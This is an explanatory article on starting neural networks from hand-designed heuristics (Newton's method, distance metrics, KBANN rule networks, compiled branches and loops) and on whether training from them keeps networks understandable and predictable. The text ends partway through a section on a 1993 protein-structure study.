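# Starting neural networks from hand-designed heuristics, and whether this makes them easier to understand and predict

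## What it means to start a network from a hand-designed heuristic

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers normally start the weights at random values and then train the network on examples to improve them. Heuristic initialisation starts instead from a heuristic, a hand-written procedure that works reasonably well on a task without being optimal. A designer rewrites the heuristic as a network, sets the weights so that the network computes it before any training, and then trains the network to improve on it. In *Deep Algorithms*, Rajagopal, Chandrasekaran and Mhaskar (2018) proposed this as a general way to design networks and expected it to help people understand and predict how the networks perform. Whether it does depends on how much of the heuristic remains after training.

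### Weights, training and the random start

A neural network consists of units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, one for each connection, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result goes on to further units, and the last layer gives the answer. The pattern of connections is called the architecture. The tractor-steering network studied in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) has 253 weights. Large language models have billions, and according to MIT News, these weights contain the model's knowledge.

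Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. Gradient descent works out, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance the other way:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. Take a network with one weight that answers w·x, and one example in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the answer is 2, the squared error is 16 and its slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3. Oksanen pictures the weights of a real network as knobs, all of which the optimiser turns a little, millions of times over. The controller that comes out works, but no one can explain why any single knob stands where it does. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a network whose weights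 already do something useful.

A network's weights start at random, rather than all at zero, so that units in the same layer can learn to compute different values. If two units in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same value and gradient descent makes the same correction to both, so they remain identical however long training runs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that a layer of such units behaves as if it had only one. To prevent this, the DeepLearning.AI lecture *random initialization* recommends drawing each weight from a bell-shaped distribution and multiplying it by a small number such as 0.01.

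Random starting values make the units differ from one another but do little else for the designer. No unit stands for anything a person chose, and if one later responds to something recognisable, it is because training happened to produce that response. When a network starts from a heuristic, the units usually differ too, because the heuristic's steps have different jobs. Each unit also starts with a unit meaning, which is the quantity or condition it stood for in the original procedure.

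### What counts as heuristic initialisation

Rajagopal and colleagues define heuristics broadly. The designer only needs a reason to think a problem is solvable, ideas about how to solve it, and the ability to write those ideas as a program. Examples include Newton's method for solving equations and recognising a handwritten digit by comparing it with stored examples. They observe that such a program often belongs to a very large family of programs that differ only in their numerical constants. The heuristic is one choice of constants, and training can search for a better one.

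Their simplest example is the distance between two lists of measurements, x and y. One can write the squared distance as

d² = (x − y)ᵀ A (x − y)

where A is a square table of numbers. With ones on the diagonal of A and zeros everywhere else, this is the ordinary squared distance of school geometry. But every entry of A is now a weight. The diagonal entries set how much each measurement counts. The zeros are added weights, which leave the heuristic as it was until training moves them. For two measurements A has four entries, and for an image of 28 by 28 pixels it has 614,656.

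Heuristic initialisation requires that the untrained network compute the heuristic and that training be free to change the weights that encode it. The second requirement rules out some similar methods. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that fills tables with statistics from a text corpus. These tables make up 97 per cent of the new model's stored weights, but they stay frozen while gradient descent trains a separate network that reads them.

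Designing a network's architecture by hand is different from setting its weights by hand. A designer can copy the structure of an algorithm, for example by unrolling a loop (turning each pass into a separate layer), and still fill the layers with random weights. The resulting network has the algorithm's structure but does not compute it. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, call an explanation "generic" if it fits every network with a given architecture, and "specific" if it depends on the actual values of the weights. To test whether those values matter, they wrote the scattering transform, a fixed method for describing image textures with filters of several sizes and directions, as a network and trained it once from the transform's weights and once from random ones. With very little training data, the network that started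 from the transform's weights classified images more accurately.

Training a network to imitate a heuristic is different from starting it from one. In imitation, a randomly initialised network learns to reproduce the heuristic's answers. It may agree with the heuristic on nearly every example but compute its answers differently, so that no unit corresponds to any step of the heuristic. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to combine prior knowledge with learning, lists four places where knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of functions the learner may choose from, the learning algorithm and the final model. Imitation adds knowledge through the training data, and a hand-designed architecture does so by narrowing the set of functions. Heuristic initialisation usually fixes some of the architecture too, but it differs from both in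 setting the learning algorithm's starting point.

The practice predates the 2018 proposal, although Rajagopal and colleagues, writing that year, knew of no earlier attempt to show exactly how a heuristic leads to a network. Around 1990, researchers began to translate if-then rules into networks and train these on examples; von Rueden and colleagues call them knowledge-based artificial neural networks. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun unrolled an iterative algorithm into layers and learned its constants from data, a case that Zhang and colleagues call canonical. RASP, a small programming language from 2021, describes computations that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out. Since 2023, a tool called Tracr has compiled RASP programs into transformer weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that those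 weights are readable because of the compiler, not training. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, reported that a general language model can write working weights directly. The results can look old-fashioned. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (2026), Toumbourou had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier, and it produced line detectors and hand-drawn digit templates. Most of these recent networks receive no further training, although Oksanen found that the written tractor controllers were a good starting point for gradient descent.

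### The claim of 2018 and an opposite opinion

In the discussion section of *Deep Algorithms*, Rajagopal and colleagues hope that practitioners will return to algorithms that deep learning had pushed aside, and add that this will "aid in the design of networks with *understandable* and *predictable* performance" (italics in the original). They define neither italicized term. They measured how well the networks classified images and solved equations before and after training, but did not test whether anyone could explain a trained network or predict what it would do.

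They don't state the argument for the claim, but it is presumably that the designer understands the heuristic, the network starts out as the heuristic, and training changes only numbers. The last step is weak because the numbers in a network are most of the program. There may be hundreds of thousands of added weights, and each one that moves away from zero creates a connection that the heuristic never had. Zhang and colleagues use the term "algorithmic alignment gap" for the result, where the architecture still follows the algorithm but the trained weights may have no clear relation to it. Their remedy is to limit how far training may move the weights, which the 2018 proposal does not do.

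However, one person who favors hand-written weights doubted that training from them would help interpretability. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes small language networks whose weights its author set by hand, without gradient descent. One network translated English into French on a corpus of about 150 sentences, and others judged grammar and sentiment. The author hoped that people who knew a model in such detail could predict its misunderstandings. A reader replied that hand-made language rules have long proved insufficient without learning from data, and asked whether learning could be added without spoiling the interpretability. The author's first idea was to add random noise to the hard-coded weights and train from there in the usual way. The author wrote that this "Doesn't really help with interpretability or alignment, but might(???) help with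 performance".

The author had not tried this, so both opinions are untested. Both sides expect some benefit to performance but disagree about whether the network would be easier to understand. Judging by other ideas in the same answer, the objection seems to have been to letting training change the rules themselves. In one of those ideas, gradient descent learns the vectors that represent word meanings, while the rules stay as written. In another, it only produces candidate rules, which a person then adds by hand.

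### What there is to understand and to predict

"Understandable" can mean that a person can say what the trained network computes. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to test this. A language model wrote networks for 17 tasks without any training, then described the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session rebuilt each network from its description alone. On all 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, the rebuilt networks were fully accurate. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, since a capable model can write a sorting network without a description. The networks' sizes are stronger evidence. On average, the rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks written without the description.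 The reader in this test was a language model, not a person, and the networks were untrained, but the same test could be applied to a trained network.

Understanding a network can also mean that its parts keep their original meaning. Either kind of understanding can be present without the other. After training, anyone can still write the distance formula's whole computation in one line, but plain gradient descent doesn't keep d² from going negative. If A comes to have 1 and −1 on its diagonal, the distinct points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at distance zero, so the unit no longer measures distance in any ordinary sense. Conversely, with 784-pixel images, d can remain a proper distance even though no one can put into words which images it treats as close.

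Even a hand-written unit can have a misleading name before training begins. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* includes a small network that should output "yum" for an apple or a banana. A commenter noticed that a unit in the middle layer was also wrongly labeled "yum". That unit switches on only if apple and banana are both present, and it subtracts from the final "yum" so that the two fruits do not count double. Any check of whether units keep their meanings during training therefore has to begin with what they computed before training.

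"Predictable" is an even looser term. In its narrowest sense, it refers to starting performance, the network's measured performance before training, which is the same as the heuristic's. In this sense, Rajagopal and colleagues are right to speak of a "known performance threshold", and a randomly started network has nothing comparable. Their digit classifier scored 77.4 per cent before training and 97.1 per cent afterwards.

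It is less clear that the threshold still holds after training. Gradient descent lowers the average loss on the training examples, but answers to some rare kind of input can still get worse, and so can results on new examples if the network overfits. An engineer can measure the trained network's performance, but could do the same for a network that started at random. The heuristic makes performance more predictable only if it supports some claim before the measurement, such as that the trained network will do no worse than the heuristic.

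The most demanding sense of prediction is foreseeing what the network does with inputs unlike those in any test. Here, knowing the algorithm can be more useful than a test score. One of the networks in the study by Mehta and colleagues finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) 1,000 times. It was fully accurate on three-digit numbers, but Mehta and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not guarantee correct outputs on all inputs. In this case, the algorithm shows where errors would start. The numbers 999 and 1 need exactly 1,000 replacements, while 5,000 and 1 would have reached only 4,000 and 1 by then. A person can work this out on paper without running the network, as long as its weights still carry out the subtraction, which would be the first thing to check after a round of gradient descent.

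## How rules, branches and loops become network weights

A program that only does arithmetic is nearly a network already. To convert it, a designer draws its data-flow graph, in which every operation is a node and every arrow carries a number from one operation to the next. A programmer would compute 2x² + 3x + 1 as (2x + 3)·x + 1, which gives four nodes: multiply x by 2, add 3, multiply by x, add 1. The constants 2, 3 and 1 become weights. The third node multiplies two values that both depend on x. An ordinary weighted-sum unit cannot do this, but training software computes gradients through a multiplication as easily as through a sum. The equation solver of Rajagopal and colleagues contains whole polynomials in this form.

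Branches and loops are harder to turn into weights because gradient descent needs quantities that it can change by small amounts. A branch depends on a test that is either true or false, and a loop runs a whole number of times.

### Branches

Suppose a heuristic computes f(x) if x is above 5 and g(x) otherwise. In the recipe of Rajagopal and colleagues, the network always computes both. A number c, which is 1 if x passes the test and 0 if it fails, then selects the result:

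output = c · f(x) + (1 − c) · g(x)

This reproduces the program exactly, and training can improve the constants inside f and g. But gradient descent can't move the threshold from 5 towards 6, even if 6 would work better. As x or the threshold changes, c stays flat and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

In *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025), Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues say that nearly every language for defining networks that includes branches has this "hard" kind. They instead use a soft branch, in which the condition is a pair of numbers (α₁, α₂), with (1, 0) for true and (0, 1) for false, and the output is α₁ times the first branch plus α₂ times the second. For a clear true or false, the output is the same as a hard branch's. But another network can now supply the pair, say (0.7, 0.3), and gradient descent can adjust that network to increase α₁ if a larger α₁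 would have reduced the error. The drawback is that in-between conditions give in-between outputs. If one branch steers ten degrees left around a tree and the other steers ten degrees right, a condition of (0.5, 0.5) steers straight into the tree.

Softening can also change a heuristic's answers before any training. The digit classifier of Rajagopal and colleagues compares an image with stored examples and averages their labels, giving each example at distance d a weight proportional to e^(−d), rather than using only the nearest example's label. Suppose a stored 3 is at distance 1 and two stored 8s are each at distance 1.5. The 3 is nearest, but its weight is 0.45 and the two 8s together have a weight of 0.55, so the network answers 8, and "the nearest example wins" is an inaccurate description of it even before training.

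### Loops

If a loop always runs the same number of times, the designer unrolls it, so the number of layers grows with the number of passes. Rajagopal and colleagues suspect this is one of the main reasons successful image classifiers are so deep.

A loop whose length depends on the data needs a ceiling. Take the instruction "halve x until it is below 1", unrolled to eight passes. Each layer computes

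new x = c · x/2 + (1 − c) · x

where c is 1 as long as x is at least 1. Starting from 20, the first five layers give 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, and the last three pass 0.625 along unchanged. Eight halvings are enough for any number below 256, but 300 comes out as about 1.17, which is wrong. As with the 1,000 subtractions in the network for greatest common divisors, the designer can work out this limit on paper.

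Because c is a hard test here, training cannot adjust how many passes the network makes. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons*, soften the count in the same way as the branch. They write 0 as the list (1, 0, 0, …), 1 as (0, 1, 0, …) and 2 as (0, 0, 1, …). If v is the starting value and the matrix M performs one pass, the loop becomes

output = n₀ · v + n₁ · Mv + n₂ · M²v + …

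For an exact count, one of the n's is 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum is the result after that many passes. The list (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives the average of the results after one and two passes. Every n has a usable gradient. In practice the list must be finite, and the experiments allow at most ten steps.

In one experiment, a network had to blur the image of a digit as many times as the digit's value, which meant learning both to read digits and to blur. An ordinary image network learned to blur all digits by roughly the same amount, while a network with a compiled loop learned to blur each digit according to its value. But a version with a random matrix in place of the compiled loop did about as well, so the benefit may have come from bringing the image and a count together in a suitable format rather than from the exact loop. The compiled loop was also less stable early in training, because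 any enlargement in one pass compounds over later passes. For example, a step that doubles its input multiplies it by 512 after nine passes.

### If-then rules

The best-known translation of rules is KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. Known facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units and final conclusions become output units. A strong link runs from each condition to the conclusion that depends on it. Every unit applies the logistic function:

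output = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − threshold))

A condition that must be true for the rule to apply gets the weight ω, and one that must be false gets −ω. The threshold is (P − ½)·ω, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. The unit's output is near 1 when the weighted sum is well above the threshold and near 0 when it is well below. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4 because it worked well in their trials.

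For the rule "A if B and C and not D", P is 2, so the weights are 4, 4 and −4 and the threshold is 6.

| B | C | D | Weighted sum minus threshold | Output of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.002 |

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and feeds these units into another unit with threshold ω/2, which a single active input is enough to exceed. To see why the separate units are necessary, suppose a conclusion follows either from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven fed one unit with equal weights, any threshold low enough for 1, 2 and 3 to activate it would also let 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it, even though they satisfy neither rule.

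KBANN cannot translate rules with variables, such as "if x is a parent of y", or rules that depend on each other in a circle. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) compares it with CIL²P, a 1999 system that can handle circular rules. CIL²P's inventors proved which set of conclusions the network computes. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) lists projects that applied the same general approach to fuzzy rules, mathematical equations and grammars.

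Since an expert's rules may leave things out, KBANN also adds inputs that the expert thinks are relevant but the rules do not mention. It then links every unit to all units one level below. The added links start with a weight of zero, and KBANN adds a tiny random number to every weight so that similar units do not stay identical. If the rule for A does not mention a fact E, training can add the condition "and not E" by moving E's weight from 0 to −4. Adding "and E" takes two changes, a weight of 4 and a threshold of 10. Adding a whole new rule is more difficult, because the rule needs its own unit and training does not create units. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, Opitz and Shavlik removed one rule from a small set, translated the remaining rules into a network, and trained it on every possible example. The network still could not fully learn when the conclusion was true.

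### Exact logic or usable gradients

A person can read an output of 0.88 as "true", but the next unit multiplies it by 4 and compares the total with a threshold set for an input of 1. Suppose a network starts with sixteen true facts and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, through four layers of two-condition rules. With KBANN's constants, the outputs of successive layers are 0.88, 0.74, 0.48 and 0.10. The final conclusion is true according to the rules, but an output of 0.10 represents it as false.

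The opposite error is also possible. A rule with one unmet condition still outputs 0.12. If five such rules feed one "any of these" unit, their combined input is 5 × 4 × 0.12 = 2.4, which is above the unit's threshold of 2. The unit then outputs 0.60, although none of the five rules holds.

Four layers is a realistic depth. One of Towell and Shavlik's rule sets recognises promoters, the short stretches of DNA before a gene. Its rules lead from letter patterns to binding regions, from the regions to "contact", and from contact and the shape of the DNA to "promoter". If just one pattern matches wherever the rules require one, and the other patterns contribute nothing, the promoter unit outputs 0.46. If two patterns match for the same region, the region's unit rises to 0.99. How closely the network follows its rules therefore depends on the example. A designer who wants to know the network's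 starting performance should measure it directly rather than assume it equals the rules' score.

Steeper units solve this problem. With ω = 10 and thresholds to match, all four layers in the sixteen-fact example output 0.99. But steeper units also make the early layers harder to train. Each layer multiplies a small change in one of the facts by ω·a·(1 − a), where a is the output of the unit the change passes through. The product of the four factors is 0.12 for ω = 4 and 0.00003 for ω = 10. Corrections from the output to the early weights shrink in the same way. So the first layers of the steep network hardly respond to training, while the soft network can still learn, although its answer is wrong. As ω grows without limit, the units become exact steps and pass no gradient.

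Towell and Shavlik had this problem at the output units, which start with outputs near 0 or 1 whether or not those are correct. If a unit outputs 0.99 and the right answer is 0, the usual squared error produces a correction of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. They switched to the cross-entropy error, for which the slope cancels out and the correction is about a hundred times larger. This helps only the output layer. Shavlik warned that rule sets often produce deep networks, in which the error signal may become too diffuse, and left the remedy as an open question. Another way to resolve the conflict is to keep the units soft during training and sharpen them later. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Towell and Shavlik waited until they were turning a trained network back into rules to make its units at least five times steeper. By then, only the thresholds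 still needed adjusting.

Another way is to avoid long chains of units. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions. In Sethi's entropy nets, even a tree ten questions deep becomes a network with only three layers. The first layer has a unit for each question, the second has a unit for each complete path through the tree, and the third has a unit for each class, which switches on if any path unit for that class does. A soft value therefore passes through at most three units, although a path unit may have many conditions.

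### Letting software do the translation

Rajagopal and colleagues translated their heuristics by hand. Hoffmann, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2021), in *Knowledge Injection via ML-based Initialization of Neural Networks*, object that each hand-made method fits only one kind of model, such as decision trees, and takes a lot of work to devise. Such methods also restrict the network's architecture, so a simple rule set may produce a network too small for the real task.

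Hoffmann and colleagues trained a second network, the "Transformation Network", to do the translation. It takes the description of a polynomial in two variables and outputs all the weights for a network with 225 hidden units. The training loss compares the polynomial's values at sample points with the outputs of the network that uses the predicted weights, so training doesn't require examples of correct weights. They trained the Transformation Network on 10,000 polynomials and tested it on 2,500 others. The average R² was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

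Even this rough translation was a useful starting point. On 2,500 artificial prediction problems, networks that started from a translated polynomial were more accurate than randomly started ones in 91 per cent of cases, and their training was 64 per cent shorter on average. Their error was only 2.7 per cent lower on average, though. The translation also loses much of what made the polynomial attractive, because the network does not start with the polynomial's performance and its 225 hidden units are not tied to individual terms. Shorter training does not make up for this if the network is meant to be understandable.

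The workshop paper *Synthesized Differentiable Programs* (Saldyt, 2022) also automates the step before translation, writing the program. An algorithm searches for a program that fits the data, a compiler translates the program into a network's weights, and gradient descent tunes the result. The program is readable, at least before the tuning, even though no person wrote it.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues instead have a person write the program and focus on making the compiler provably correct. Their soft branches belong to Cajal, a small programming language that compiles to matrices. A Cajal program must use each variable exactly once when it runs, which makes it a linear function, so a matrix can compute it. This is also why true and false need two numbers each. If true were 2 and false were 5, no single multiplication could turn both into 2, as the program "return true either way" requires.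 If true is (1, 0) and false is (0, 1), the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) turns both into (1, 0). Unlike KBANN's units, these matrices can pass (1, 0) through any number of layers without making it less exact, and gradients still pass through them.

However, the first version of the language has only true, false, branches and functions. Functions that act on other functions also soon take many numbers to represent. A function from one truth value to another takes 4, a function between two such functions takes 16, and the next level takes 256.

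Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved that if a complete program returns true or false, the compiled network outputs the vector for that value. The proof does not cover inputs from a trained network, which might supply a vector such as (1.3, 4.7) that represents neither true nor false. No one can calculate exactly how such a combination of networks will learn, so the researchers ran experiments.

In the first task, a network had to return an image unchanged if it showed a 1 and otherwise turn it into a 1. The Cajal version had one part that decided whether the image was a 1, a fixed path that copied the image and a part that drew a 1. An ordinary network with the same total number of hidden units learned to draw the same 1 whatever the input. The Cajal version also learned to return 1s almost unchanged, and it did better across the learning rates and batch sizes that Velez-Ginorio and colleagues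 tried. But copying was the hardest part of the task, and the Cajal version had it built in. The researchers think some ordinary network could probably learn the task too.

The trained Cajal network failed to copy a 1 that looked rather like a 2. The researchers knew from the program which part of the network decided whether an image was a 1, and that part's output showed that it had classified this image as something else. When they corrected the output by hand, the network copied the image. They then added a penalty for wrong decisions at that point, and training fixed the error. This is only one image, but it is the kind of understanding that the 2018 proposal was meant to make possible, and an ordinary network has no part assigned to such a decision in advance. The program did not guarantee sensible decisions, however. The network used the copying path for every image during the first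 100 updates, had stopped using it by update 150, and only later began to copy just the 1s.

In a second experiment, the networks were given two digits and had to determine whether both were even or both odd. The version with a compiled branch learned faster than an ordinary network and needed less data. A third version replaced the branch with eight trainable weights that started at random values, and its results fell in between. The compiled branch had no trainable weights, so training could not improve it. The experiment did not include a network in which those eight weights started at their compiled values and were then trained.

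## Adding adjustable weights to a heuristic and training it

To improve a translated heuristic, the designer has to let training change some of its constants, and can also add new ones. These choices determine the set of programs that training can search.

### One heuristic, many families

The squared distance (x − y)ᵀA(x − y) is Euclidean when A is the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Suppose x and y hold the height and arm length of two people, in suitable units, and training changes both zeros to −0.9. If one person exceeds the other by 1 in both measurements, their squared distance falls from 2 to 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. If one is taller by 1 but has arms shorter by 1, it rises from 2 to 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8. The new distance mostly ignores differences in overall size and responds to differences in proportions. With only two measurements, a person can see this directly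 from A.

The designer decides how large the family is. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, A has 784 adjustable weights if only its diagonal may change and 614,656 if every entry may. Rajagopal and colleagues point out an intermediate choice with 3,025 independent weights, in which A has the repeating pattern of a convolution, an operation that applies the same weights at every position in an image. All three families contain I, so they have the same starting performance. The designer can also run several copies of the distance calculation in parallel and combine their results. Rajagopal and colleagues call the whole process of adding weights "tensorization".

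Restricting the weights can also preserve what the result means. *Distance Metric Learning for Kernel Machines* (2012) writes A as LᵀL, so that d² is the ordinary squared distance between Lx and Ly. If training adjusts L instead of A, d² cannot become negative, and starting with L = I still gives the original heuristic.

An added weight has to leave the heuristic unchanged at first and still respond to training. Starting the weight at zero usually does both, but training fails if two added weights are multiplied together and both start at zero. For example, suppose the term v·u·x is added to an output, with u and v both zero. Changing either weight alone doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. If u starts at 0.5 and v at zero, the output is still unchanged, but gradient descent can change v.

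Rajagopal and colleagues argue that training will almost always improve a heuristic, since the error only needs a non-zero slope with respect to the new weights. They conclude that people are very unlikely to design the best heuristic for a particular dataset. This is right for the error on the training examples, provided the steps are small enough, since it would be remarkable if all 614,656 slopes were zero. But because training would lower this error for almost any heuristic, a lower training error is weak evidence that the search has found anything useful, and results on new examples matter much more.

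### Newton's method with trained steps

Newton's method solves an equation F(x) = 0 by improving a guess repeatedly:

while |F(x)| > ε: new x = x − α · F(x) / F′(x)

Here F′ is the slope of F, ε is the error the user will accept and α is the step length, normally 1. (The loop printed in *Deep Algorithms* has the stopping test and the sign of the step reversed, but its later formula for a network layer has the correct sign.)

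To find the square root of S, set F(x) = x² − S, which has slope 2x. One step from x = 1 gives

1 + α(S − 1)/2

With α = 1, the estimate is 1.5 for S = 2 and 2 for S = 3, both above the true roots, 1.414 and 1.732. The best α is 2/(√S + 1), which is 0.828 for S = 2 and 0.732 for S = 3. No single α is exact for both, so the trained value is a compromise that depends on the mix of training problems. If 2 and 3 are equally common and training minimises the average of (x² − S)², α ends up at about 0.745 and the two estimates are 1.373 and 1.745. With more 2s, α would be closer to 0.828.

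This is about as understandable as a trained network can be. The weight is still a step length, and a reader can work out from it which inputs the network suits. The ideal step for S = 2.8 is 0.745, so the network suits numbers of roughly that size. The reader can also use the formula to find where training has made the heuristic worse. For S = 1.1, the root is 1.049, and the ordinary step gives 1.050 while the trained step gives 1.037. *Learning to solve TV regularized problems with unrolled algorithms* (2020) warns more generally that an unrolled algorithm, even if it starts out identical to the original, is valid after training only for inputs like those it trained on.

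DeepNewton, the solver by Rajagopal and colleagues, has three passes and a larger set of weights. Each pass computes three candidates, with step lengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and keeps the one that comes closest to satisfying the equation. This is a simple line search. For S = 3 and x = 1, the candidates are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, whose squares are 2.25, 4 and 6.25, so the pass keeps 1.5. Each pass has its own trainable step lengths. DeepNewton also has a term that lets the slope F′ shift the estimate directly, whose weights start at zero. Training did not require known roots, because an estimate can be checked by substituting it into the equation.

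Rajagopal and colleagues report these mean squared errors on a small class of equations:

| Method | Square roots | Fifth roots | Polynomials, one unknown | Polynomials, two unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newton | 0.7658 | 2.2511 | 0.0588 | not given |
| Newton with line search | 0.0195 | 0.1286 | 0.0699 | 0.0331 |
| DeepNewton, after training | 0.0070 | 0.0560 | 0.0287 | 0.0225 |

Training reduced the error in every column, by 64 per cent for square roots and 32 per cent for systems with two unknowns. For square roots, however, the hand-designed line search reduced the error far more than training did, by a factor of 39 compared with a further 2.8. For polynomials in one unknown, the line search slightly increased the error, and training then brought it below its original level.

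Most of the error in these averages, including the 0.77, probably comes from a few equations where the first guess was poor. Starting from 1, three ordinary Newton steps give the square root of 2 to within 0.000003, but for the square root of 100 they give 15.03 instead of 10. Training can greatly lower the average error while making the easy cases slightly worse, as with S = 1.1.

More passes would also reduce the error, without any training. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) constructs networks by hand that approximate Newton's iterations for roots to within a chosen error over a chosen range of inputs. Training gives a better answer after a fixed number of passes, so in practice it saves time. The best-known example is the 2010 network of Gregor and LeCun, who unrolled ISTA, an algorithm for describing a signal with as few building blocks as possible. According to *Algorithm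 Unrolling* (2019), the trained network reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA.

Engineers in signal processing call this approach deep unfolding, and they differ in how much they let training change. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, explain that a single solver can lead to very different networks. Some designers train only the solver's settings, while others add correction terms or put a separate neural network inside every pass. *Slack-Free Deep-Unfolded Combinatorial Optimization Solver for Inequality Constraints* (2026) trains only step sizes. In its simplest example, a solver with T passes has T trainable weights, and each is easy to interpret because it is still the step size of a known algorithm. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) also trains only the step sizes, in this case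 for ISTA, and like DeepNewton it trains without correct answers.

DeepNewton departs further from its original heuristic. Its step lengths keep their meaning after training, but the added slope term has no counterpart in Newton's method, and once that term's weights move away from zero, the solver may no longer stop at an exact root. A designer who wants an interpretable solver has a reason to leave such terms out, even if they would lower the error.

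### Comparing images with stored examples

The digit classifier of Rajagopal and colleagues measures how far an image is from each stored example. Pixel-by-pixel comparison works poorly, because a 7 drawn two pixels further to the right overlaps little with the original. Their distance measure therefore compares small patches, allows each patch to shift and rotate a little, and keeps the closest match. It also adds a penalty when neighbouring patches need very different shifts. If the whole 7 has moved to the right, all its patches shift together and the penalty is small. Bending a 3 into an 8 would require patches to move in different directions, so the penalty would be larger.

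The network built from this heuristic, ClusterNet, allows shifts but not rotations. Training can change almost everything in it, including the pixels of the stored examples, their labels and the strength of the penalty. Each example also has a trainable mask, which sets how much each pixel counts and starts as all ones. A trainable table mixes the examples' scores and can start as the identity matrix. With ten stored examples per digit, the network has about 168,000 weights. Nearly half of these are the examples' pixels, so a stored 3 may no longer look like a 3 after training.

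Accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, rose from 77.4 to 97.1 per cent after about ten passes through the training images. The gain was largest where the heuristic had been weakest. Before training, the network recognised only 60.8 per cent of the 9s and mistook 19.8 per cent for 4s. Afterwards it recognised 96.8 per cent and mistook 0.8 per cent for 4s. Accuracy improved on all ten digits, so in this case the heuristic's accuracy on each digit was a lower bound on the trained network's.

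An accuracy of 97 per cent matches simple deep networks, but convolutional networks had exceeded 99 per cent on these digits since the late 1990s. Rajagopal and colleagues describe their result as a match for deep networks, though they also say that they did not set out to beat conventional networks and used only basic training methods.

On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the paper reports an accuracy of 74.1 per cent before training and 90.01 per cent after it, but the untrained network had 25 stored examples per class and the trained one had 10. Since clothing needed 20 to 30 examples per class to reach about the same initial accuracy as the digits, the network with 10 probably started below 74.1 per cent and gained more than the two figures suggest. Networks with more examples started better, but some levelled off after 100 passes at values not much above 90 per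 cent, so the better start did not lead to a correspondingly better result. The trained network recognised only 71 per cent of shirts, which it often mistook for T-shirts, pullovers or coats.

Neither experiment compares the network with a copy that started from random weights, so it is impossible to know how much of the 97.1 per cent came from the heuristic and how much from training 168,000 weights on 60,000 images. Rajagopal and colleagues acknowledge that a design based on human intuition could make the best weights harder to find, though they think better initial weights might compensate. They also did not test the networks on data that differed from the training data, such as tilted digits or equations from another range. The experiments show that training can improve two heuristics, but they did not measure how well people could understand the networks.

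### An earlier test on proteins

Twenty-five years earlier, *Using Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Improve Algorithms* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1993) had compared a trained heuristic with an ordinary network. The heuristic was the Chou-Fasman method, which biologists had developed to predict the local shape of proteins. A protein is a string of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. Some stretches form a helix, others form a flat strand, and biologists call the rest coil. The method finds places where a helix is likely to begin and extends it both ways until it reaches amino acids that tend to break a helix. It finds strands the same way and predicts coil everywhere else.

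In Maclin and Shavlik's version, a helix can begin where the scores of six neighbouring amino acids total more than 4 in favour and less than 2 against. Alanine scores 1.29 in favour, lysine scores 0.54 in favour and glycine scores 1.38 against. Four alanines, a lysine and a glycine total 5.70 in favour and 1.38 against, so a helix can begin there. If a second glycine replaces the lysine, the total against rises to 2.76 and a helix cannot begin.

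Maclin and Shavlik used these scores to set the network's initial weights and translated the rules with an extended form of KBANN, which also adds weak links. They needed the extension because a helix continues from one amino acid to the next, so the prediction at one position depends on the one before it. The network therefore receives its own previous output as an extra input.

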